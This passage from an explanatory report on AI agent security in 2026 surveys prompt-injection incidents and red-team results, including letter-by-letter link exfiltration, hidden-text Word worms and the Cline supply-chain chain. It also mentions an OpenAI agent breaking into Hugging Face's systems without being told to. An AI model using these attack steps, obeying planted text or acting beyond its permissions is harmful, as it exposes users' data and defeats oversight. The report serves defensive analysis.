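| Superhuman's email assistant, January | Loading images from a Google address that also hosts forms | Text from dozens of emails, some of them financial, legal or medical |
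| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, January | Sending data to Anthropic's own servers | Any file the agent could see, uploaded to the attacker's Anthropic account |
| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, May | Emailing the user herself without approval | Links for downloading her files, once she opened the message |
| Claude's ordinary chatbot, July | Following links on pages it had already opened | The user's name, home city and employer |

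The last attack required little. Rules blocked Claude from inventing a web address and putting private data in it, so Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out her name. Each time Claude clicked a link, the site received one letter of her name.

All four sets of rules worked as written, but a rule that lists addresses doesn't control who can collect the data sent there. Anthropic's servers, for example, accept uploads from any paying customer, including an attacker. Designers can close such a gap permanently once they notice it. Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched, and no new wording can restore that ability. Superhuman also issued a fix.

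Later that summer the security firm Varonis found that a specially made link could get Microsoft Copilot to run an attacker's prompt and leak the user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

Other attacks exploit mistakes in the software around the model and involve no injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one against Anthropic's Chrome extension, which runs nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button. The extension never checked that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had told Claude to act without asking, it would do so silently. This attack is harder to carry out than sending an email because the victim must first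 install a malicious extension, but a model that resisted every injection would still be vulnerable to it.

### A document that copies its own instructions

The attack on Word that Måløy disclosed on 28 July 2026 is harder to stop with a rule about destinations, because the harm appears in the document the user asked for. He hid instructions in tiny white text. A person can't see them, but Copilot removes colour and font size first, so it reads them like any other text (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). When someone uses that document as a source for a new one, Copilot may carry out the instructions and copy them into the new file, which can then infect others.

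A hidden prompt in a Word document could halve the figures in a financial report, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Colleagues might base decisions on the report for weeks before anyone checked it against the original data. Microsoft had 144 days before Måløy published but produced only partial mitigations, according to McCann (2026), in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs*. Måløy withheld the exact text of the prompt, and there are no known infections outside his tests.

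Partial mitigations can be more useful against an attack that spreads than against a single theft. Suppose that each infected document infects *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, one planted document leads to a total of about

1 / (1 − *R*)

infected documents, including itself, and the outbreak dies out. If *R* is above 1, it can keep growing. The real value is unknown, but if it were 1.6, a fix that blocked only half of the copying would reduce it to 0.8, and each planted document would lead to about five infected ones. A defence that fails half the time would be hopeless for protecting a secret, but here it would stop the epidemic. Attackers could still revise the hidden text to get around the fix, so Microsoft would have to keep measuring how well it worked.

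### OpenClaw

OpenClaw was released without any company deciding that it was secure enough for the public. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, wrote it as an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. At two months old, it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is a kind of public bookmark. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* soon reported more than 170,000. Some users let the agent trade on their behalf.

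The agent's add-on store was an early weakness. Anyone could publish "skills" that users downloaded to teach the agent new tasks. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill that promised to help people think like Elon Musk, then wrote a script that added 4,000 false downloads to make it look popular, 404 Media reported. The skill was harmless and only showed users a warning that someone could have hacked them. Criminals also uploaded skills. In early February 2026, the firm Koi Security counted 341 malicious ones, many of which tried to install software that steals passwords.

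Persuading people to install a malicious program is an old kind of attack. OpenClaw made it more dangerous because people installed the program in an assistant that already had access to their files, messages and accounts.

Some employers quickly restricted these agents. Wired reported in February that a Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Other companies ran similar agents under tighter control. OpenAI, for example, says that internally it runs agents in an isolated environment, reviews their actions automatically, gives each agent a separate identity and records what it does. A person who installs OpenClaw on a family computer is unlikely to set up similar controls.

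### Six thousand emails

The best result in OpenClaw's favour is Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its security instructions, about fifteen lines long, told it never to reveal the file of secrets, change its own files, run code from an email or send data elsewhere. It had no special filter or outside check.

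*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first three days, when 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails to the agent, Fiu. Some senders posed as an administrator or an auditor, and one claimed to be Fiu writing from the future. Crude attempts failed immediately. Fake support tickets and other requests that looked legitimate "got closer", Irarrázaval wrote, but also failed.

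If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, a standard calculation puts the highest plausible success rate (at 95% confidence) at about

3 / 6,000 = 0.05%

or one in 2,000. An attacker who wrote to a million such assistants could still succeed up to 500 times at that rate.

The attempts weren't independent, though. Fiu kept a memory, and by around the 500th email it had recorded that the messages were probably part of a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Many of the 6,000 attempts therefore tested an assistant that was expecting an attack, and it may hardly have read some of them. An assistant can stay secure by ignoring email that its owner wants it to handle, and the challenge didn't measure how well Fiu would have handled such email.

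Attackers also learned little from each failure. Most sent one message, and Irarrázaval thinks someone who exchanged 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker, which could adjust its text after each try, nearly always succeeded against an assistant built on a related Claude model. Its goal was easier, since it needed only an unauthorised reply, but the feedback probably explains much of its higher success rate. Irarrázaval concluded that clear instructions and a capable model had stopped basic attacks, but did not settle whether they would stop skilled attackers with time and a motive.

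### Attacks on real users

The clearest case of a criminal using prompt injection against a coding agent's maker is the attack on Cline in early 2026. Cline used Claude to sort the bug reports that strangers filed on its public GitHub page, and had given it permission to run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found a way to get from there to Cline's customers:

1. Someone files a bug report whose title tells Claude to install a package. Claude does so, and the package runs the attacker's code.
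2. The sorting job has no access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software, but it shares a store of temporary files with the job that builds the nightly release. The attacker's code replaces files in that store.
3. The nightly job loads the altered files, which steal the publishing credentials.
4. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline, and customers install it.

Khan reported this to Cline, which did not deal with it promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a tampered version, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines and did nothing worse, according to Willison. Cline withdrew it. The attacker could instead have stolen passwords or wiped files on every computer that installed the update.

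Cline had kept the important credentials away from the agent, as security guidance recommends. The separation failed because of a shared store of files that had nothing to do with language models. A designer who wants to limit what a hijacked agent can do must therefore find every way one part of the system can affect another.

A second attack, reported in June 2026, needed hardly any skill. Meta had connected an AI support assistant to the process for recovering lost Instagram accounts. Attackers took over high-profile accounts by asking the assistant to link them to new email addresses. Willison thought this barely qualified as prompt injection, and the attackers talked to the assistant themselves, so it was not indirect. The attack better fits Hardy's account of the confused deputy, because the assistant had the authority to change any account but no reliable way to check who was making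 a request. Ordinary code that required proof of ownership before any change would have prevented it.

Attackers have also planted instructions where coding agents will find them. In late October 2026, the software company JFrog reported 42 code repositories containing malicious instruction files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). Coding agents read such files automatically when they open a project, so a programmer who downloads one of these repositories may expose her passwords before she has looked at its contents. Workloft, which runs its own coding agent, doesn't mention any victims.

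*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of these detections must be false alarms or researchers' tests, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. But if the share of prompts rose fivefold, it was about 0.2% in March, so false alarms at a constant rate could account for at most 0.2% of prompts in May. Unless Check Point changed its detector or its mix of customers, most of the increase came from more text that looked like an attack. Security companies benefit when such figures rise, so an independent count would be more convincing.

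### Muse and Dots

In autumn 2026 two of the largest AI companies released agents with about as much access as OpenClaw. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. Users connect it to their email, calendars and other accounts, and it can work unattended, write its own tools and make purchases. The broadcaster CNA reported Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. The number who had connected an inbox may be much smaller.

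Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a post by one of the engineers in charge, admits that Meta's own trials "didn't always work out as planned". His team designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker might already control the agent. Each user gets a separate computer in Meta's cloud, divided into two areas:

- The agent works in an isolated area with the user's files and the tools it runs. It never sees her real passwords.
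- The other area holds the passwords, classifiers that look for injections, and Sentinel, a program that checks everything the agent sends to the outside world. The agent has no power to override Sentinel.

Muse handles untrusted text and private data and takes outgoing actions, so under Meta's own Rule of Two it needs supervision, which Sentinel and requests for the user's approval are supposed to provide.

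Meta also pays outsiders who find flaws, up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most valuable reports. The smaller sum is about six times the average loss in a fraud complaint to the FBI, so a researcher with a working attack would usually earn more by reporting it than by using it to steal from one person. Someone who could use it on thousands of people might still choose to steal.

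Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta had hurried to repair a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Later in September, Reuters (2026) reported in *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* that another flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud computer. An outside researcher had reported that flaw through the reward programme, and Meta strengthened its safety warning.

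The most serious demonstration came from the security firm NebuSec on 20 November. A malicious web page opened by Muse could extract and alter the user's conversations and stored memories without any request for approval. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in Linux, the underlying operating system, to take over the whole cloud computer. That gave them the stored passwords and control of Sentinel itself, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). They did not reach any other user's computer.

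NebuSec thinks each of Meta's controls worked as designed, although the attack got through them all. The separation between users limited the damage, since a break-in at one user's machine could otherwise have spread to 10 million. But it would not help a user whose email passwords were stolen. Outside controls are also software, and a complicated system of them gives attackers more places to look for mistakes. Anderson's advice to keep the security-critical part small is hard to follow for an agent that has a full computer and a web browser. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the flaws before publication.

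OpenAI announced its own version, Dots, on 29 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) pointed out that this was less than a day after the company had delayed a new model over safety concerns. Dots use an existing model, GPT-6 Astra. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first only subscribers to OpenAI's more expensive plans could use them, but on 2 December the company opened them to people paying $20 a month, Fortune reported.

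OpenAI's safeguards for dots resemble Meta's. The company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, access only to the apps a user connects, rules the user can write, and a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people use dots. Dots have also been widely available for only a few days, so the lack of a known theft is not yet evidence about their security.

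### Has the predicted disaster happened?

In January, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within the year. In the worst version he imagined, a prompt injection would infect a programmer's computer, add itself to the software packages she published, and spread to everyone who installed them. He expected a disaster because so many people, himself included, were running coding agents with almost unlimited access to their machines and growing less cautious each time nothing went wrong.

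By early December no such disaster had occurred. The attack on Cline came closest, because an injection led to a tampered package on customers' computers. But it didn't spread from one programmer to the next, and the attacker chose a nearly harmless payload. OpenAI's agent did break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, as Willison recounted, but no outsider had told it to, so this was not the kind of failure he predicted.

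Willison wrote in January that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack, "and every six months it doesn't happen". In May he described the disaster as one "that we still haven't seen", and in August he said he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. His failed predictions are a good reason to doubt his timing but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the Cline attack showed that most of the steps work outside a laboratory. Customers escaped serious harm because of what the attacker chose to put in the package, not because of any defence.

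### Why are the known losses so small?

Losses may have been low because few criminals have tried to attack agents. Until autumn 2026, relatively few people had given an agent lasting access to their mail and money, and thieves could earn a good living from older methods. The people who took over Instagram accounts did so by asking for them. If few attempts are the main reason, losses should grow as Muse and Dots gain users, and past losses will have been a poor guide to future ones. Check Point's figures give some support to this explanation, but they cover only three months.

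Better defences probably explain part of it. Thousands of amateurs failed to fool Fiu, and companies fixed many of the holes researchers showed them before any criminals are known to have used them. But skilled researchers were still getting through in November. The defences seem to have raised the skill an attacker needs, which would keep out most criminals as long as the skilled ones find easier work elsewhere.

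The third explanation is that many attacks go unnoticed or unreported. The five known cases could be five out of 10 attacks or five out of 1,000, and we can't tell which from the count alone. But the attacks on Cline and Instagram both left visible signs. Cline's makers could see a software version they had not released, and Instagram account owners could no longer log in. Most of the demonstrated attacks would have left no sign the victim could see. Someone whose assistant had copied a few emails to a stranger would still receive her summary, and if the emails later helped a blackmailer or a competitor, she would have little reason to suspect the assistant.

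The scarcity of known losses is therefore fairly good evidence that hijacked agents have rarely stolen money so far. People notice and complain when money disappears from their bank accounts, so if agents had been emptying accounts in large numbers, banks and police would probably have seen a pattern by now. Reports of such thefts are instead rare and hard to confirm. The scarcity is much weaker evidence that the theft of information has been uncommon, which is the harm the lethal trifecta describes and one that nobody can reverse.

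The companies are better placed than their customers to find out whether their agents have been attacked. Meta and OpenAI run these agents on their own computers, and could search their records for signs of an attack each time a researcher reports a new method. Microsoft said publicly that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Meta had not commented publicly on NebuSec's findings when The Hacker News reported them, and NebuSec did not say in its account whether anyone had used the flaws to reach users' data before Meta fixed them.

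## How much harder to attack have agents become?

Known losses depend partly on how often criminals try, so they are a poor guide to how well agents resist attack. Companies measure resistance more directly by attacking their own agents, and they publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The attack success rates in these reports have dropped steeply since 2025. If they keep dropping, gradual improvement might substitute for the robust solution Willison asked for in 2022. But a low rate in a test is only useful if it holds when attackers try new methods.

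### What the tests count

In July 2026 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 5, and several older ones in 129 simulated web scenarios. Each scenario contained an attack that the agent was certain to encounter, and the attacker had ten attempts at it. A program checked whether the agent had followed the injected instructions. Against Opus 4.8, one of the older models, without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts worked, and at least one attempt worked in 81 of the 129 scenarios (63%). The 31.5% figure is closer to the risk from a single hostile page, while the 63% figure is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

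Anthropic usually gives one rate for the model alone and another with safeguards. In some tests the safeguards are "probes", which inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Others use auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Customers of Anthropic's browser products get such protection, but VentureBeat points out that developers who build their own agents on the bare model do not. The rate without safeguards is the relevant one for those developers.

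A test can also be less adaptive than it sounds. For coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the new ones without further training. The result shows how well attacks developed on old models carry over to new ones, and an attacker who practised on the new model might do better.

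### From the Chrome extension to Opus 5

When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in August 2025, 11.2% of its test attacks succeeded despite the safeguards. By November it had a new attacker, which combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. The results Anthropic published make it possible to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better safeguards:

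| Share of attempts that succeeded | Model alone | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards cut Sonnet 4's attack success rate by about four fifths. Switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards cut it by less than a third. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that the problem was far from solved.

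The results for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, depended heavily on the kind of work. VentureBeat reported that in a constrained coding environment no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so a different result in one scenario would change the rate by about seven points.

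Opus 4.8 followed in May. According to VentureBeat, its attack success rate in the browser was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's July system card gives 0.08% for the same model in auto mode. In coding, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7.

The July card is the best evidence of progress because it tests Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 side by side. This table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, with both models reasoning before they acted:

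| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards were the probes in the first two settings and auto mode in the browser. Without these safeguards, Opus 5 was still much harder to attack than a model released two months earlier, especially in the browser.

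The zero in the last column attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that it applied only with auto mode on. Auto mode had already protected Opus 4.8 in 128 of the 129 scenarios, so Opus 5 improved on it by one scenario.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. Without safeguards, 5.9% of browser attempts worked against Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not put on general sale, in results published in May, and 29.7% worked against the later Mythos 5 in July's results. The two tests appear to be the same, since Opus 4.8 has the same score in both. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.93%. Mythos 5's rate also fell to zero with auto mode, so a customer using it would have been protected from these attacks even though the model itself was easier to attack.

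### Comparing the companies

Buyers can't directly compare the figures that companies publish. In spring 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks that arrived through connected apps. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5% for a browser, because a higher score is better on OpenAI's scale and its test covered only one setting. Meta published a rate of 1.75% for its protective software on AgentDojo, and Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. VentureBeat compared the four companies and found no industry standard for such tests.

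The closest thing to a common measure is Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, built with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. People competed to write attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several of them. The score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The benchmark covers coding, graphical interfaces and other tools, and the attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or making payments.

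In July the benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By September it had about 1,800 attacks, and Anthropic's version covered 37 scenarios. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July | Success within 15 attempts, September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
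| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The rates can be compared, with some care, only within a column. The three models that appear in both columns all have higher rates in September, most likely because the benchmark had gained harder attacks. Comparing July's 2.0% for Opus 5 with September's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the rate had halved, but on the same attacks it fell by almost four fifths.

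Even within a column, the test conditions differ. Anthropic's models had no protection aimed specifically at prompt injection, OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, and other companies' public services may or may not include some. Models that competitors had attacked while writing the test also tend to do worse, because some attacks are tailored to them. Anthropic left such models out in September. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between Claude and its rivals in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to one attempt (3.1%) than Opus 5 was to fifteen.

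OpenAI's test shows a bigger improvement than Gray Swan's. OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, the automated attacker introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), then tested it with GPT-Red attacks. The share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which outsiders wrote, the rate fell about threefold. The two tests count attempts differently, but a model will probably do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

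Mistakes in testing can affect results as much as differences in method. In September, Anthropic disclosed that some runs labelled "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without reasoning first, had allowed it to reason. Correcting the error raised the July rate for Opus 5 on a graphical interface in that mode from 0.39% to 3.57%.

All three companies have since released newer models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. The September figures don't apply to them, as the case of Mythos 5 shows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, has a report on Gemini 4 Neon, but the headline results concern cheating on tasks and help with chemical and biological weapons, not how hard the model is to attack.

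### What zero successes can rule out

Anthropic also paid for an outside test of Claude Code. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. As Willison reported in August, none of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

As with the 6,000 failed emails to Fiu, a clean result still leaves room for a success rate above zero. For *n* independent attempts, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the *p* that would produce no successes only 5% of the time:

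(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 129 trials this gives about 2.3%, and for 720 trials about 0.4%. The two numbers count different things, however. The 129 are scenarios with ten attempts each, while the 720 are single attempts. Calculating both limits for both tests gives a fairer comparison:

| Test with no successes | Limit per attempt | Limit per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in the browser, 129 scenarios and 1,290 attempts | 0.23% | 2.3% |
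| Claude Code, 72 scenarios and 720 attempts | 0.42% | 4.1% |

The limits per attempt are probably too tight, because they assume that ten tries at one scenario are as informative as one try at each of ten scenarios. An agent that resists one attack in a scenario is likely to resist similar attacks there, so repeated tries add less information. The limits per scenario avoid that assumption but are looser. Either way, these tests are far too small to show that attacks almost never work. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent attempts without a success.

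The main limitation, which a bigger test would not remove, is that the formula treats the trials as a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but testers can only sample from attacks they know how to produce. The number of earlier failed attacks doesn't limit how often a method no tester has tried will work. Within weeks of the Trajectory Labs results, Rehberger reported a reliable way to compromise Claude Code in auto mode.

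OpenAI's tests of dots show the same limitation within one company. An automated attacker rewrote hostile emails in response to what the agent did, and had information about the agent's tools and its rules for asking permission. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. Each email went to an agent with no memory of the earlier ones, so unlike Fiu, the agent could not have learned from them that it was under attack. In a second test, OpenAI sent 16,600 hostile emails mixed with twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded.

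Human testers did better, finding weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules in response. It released dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities, because attacks using them generally needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. The perfect score was therefore accurate for the automated attacker, but people already knew of attacks it didn't use. Anthropic had written in November 2025 that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

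### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

The clearest measurement of what a new attacker can do comes from Anthropic's September card. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported the results of both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In this table the probes are on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, earlier Shade | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade | Scenarios broken, earlier Shade | Scenarios broken, stronger Shade |
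|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 18.21% | 11 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 15.76% | 5 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 12.80% | 18 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose about 47-fold, even though the scenarios and defences stayed the same. Without the probes, the rate reached 90.93%. Anyone who had seen only the earlier result would have thought Opus 5 was very hard to hijack.

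These figures overstate the danger to customers in two ways. First, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios it would later attack. Anthropic considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, in which an attacker doesn't know the victim's setup and may attract attention by trying 200 times. However, a criminal can practise on his own subscription without alerting a victim. Second, the test left out the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against Claude Code in auto mode.

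Fable 5.1's result was worse because of a safeguard against a different danger. Anthropic checks requests to the model for signs of hacking or biological misuse, and when a check blocks one, an older model may answer instead. In the coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8 this way. In the version of the test without probes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how the checks interact.

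The 2,826 failures are an encouraging sign that training can produce a model that resists even the stronger attacker. But they may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because it kept only the requests that the check hadn't flagged as suspicious. Gray Swan also did not train the attacker on Fable 5.1 itself.

The two versions of Shade give mixed evidence on whether gradual improvement is enough. Each generation of defences has made known attacks much less likely to work, which lowers expected losses in an ordinary week. In the earlier example, where the agent's expected loss was four cents a session, cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce that loss to 0.4 cents. But most of the risk in that example came from the rare week in which someone found a method that worked half the time. A better score against last year's attacks doesn't show that such weeks have become rarer or milder.

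### What Schneier and Willison made of it

Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and his colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the company should have titled its August announcement about auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Schneier was impressed by the numbers but didn't change his view of the underlying problem. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (31 July 2026) reprints the Gray Swan comparison and adds that prevention is "impossible in the general case", but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The claim of progress is well supported. The claim of impossibility goes further than his January article with Raghavan, which left the question open. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks and didn't prove that prompt injection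 can't be prevented, and that other model designs might be possible.

Willison wrote on 8 August that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for users of Claude Code. He wasn't convinced, because he could imagine an attack that he didn't see how auto mode could stop. A software package's ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests might tell the agent to fetch some files using a second package, which would steal the user's data. Programmers follow instructions like these every day, so the agent would have little reason to treat them as hostile.

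After Rehberger's report later that month, Willison agreed with him that an agent that might attract an attacker is only safe to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The advice included restricting the agent's network access and keeping passwords and personal files away from it. On 30 August Willison added a correction. The attacker had exploited the environment in which the agent ran its code, and the model had never obeyed instructions from the attacker's website, so this was not a classic prompt injection. The attack could have worked even against a model that ignored every injected instruction.

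## Should whole models be withheld on security grounds?

Until 2026, the argument about waiting mostly concerned agents that a stranger could hijack, for example through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page. That year, AI companies and the US government held back whole models because of what a criminal customer might do with them, or because of what the models might do with no attacker involved. Preventing prompt injection does not address misuse by customers, since a model that ignored all planted instructions and obeyed only its user could still be very useful to a criminal who subscribed to it.

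| Danger | Who wants the harm | Would a complete fix for prompt injection remove it? | Would keeping the model from the public remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | A stranger whose text the agent reads | Yes | For customers, but not for the company's own staff |
| Misuse | The user | No | Mostly, unless somebody steals the model or a rival releases a similar one |
| Unauthorised action by the model | Nobody | No | No, because it can happen during testing |

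The defences differ too. A designer can make an inbox assistant safer by removing its ability to send mail, but a criminal can connect a model to whatever tools he likes. The model gives him the skill he lacks to find and exploit a flaw in someone's network. To stop him, the company must train the model to refuse, block his requests, or withhold the model from him.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories, and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models needed protections it could not yet provide. Some of these protections were for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model on his own computers without Anthropic's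 safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*, describes tighter security against theft of the weights and narrow measures against using the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took these steps as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. thezvi argued that if a company might soon need such protection, it already needs it. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards because the policy required it to, so it didn't have to delay the model.

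By early 2026 Anthropic had rewritten and weakened the promise, saying it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the companies had helped create this race by stalling laws that would have bound all of them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates what a model can do and separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This version covers only severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars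 in economic damage, so the theft of someone's email would not count.

For cybersecurity, the framework has two ratings:

| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, and have safeguards against misuse before release |
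| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well, and "halt further development" until it has specified a standard for them |

The halt resembles Willison's 2022 position, but OpenAI can end it without a robust solution. The safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do, after advice from an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what a Critical rating would require.

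The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies' promises therefore came to depend partly on what their competitors did.

These promises now have some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although they can still revise it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice.

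### Mythos, Fable and the June order

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first prominent case of 2026. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had anything similar. In April the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

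The value of such a head start depends on competitors. If a company withholds a model for six months but a rival sells an equally capable one after a month, defenders get a head start of only one month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that, within weeks, the AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Claude Mythos Preview's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take longer to catch up. The Institute put their lag at six to ten months in 2025 and found a narrower gap in early 2026, but it warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

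Withholding a model probably delays attackers by months, which helps only if defenders repair flaws faster than they otherwise would. It also denies the model to defenders who aren't on the list of approved users, even though many of them need it for the same work.

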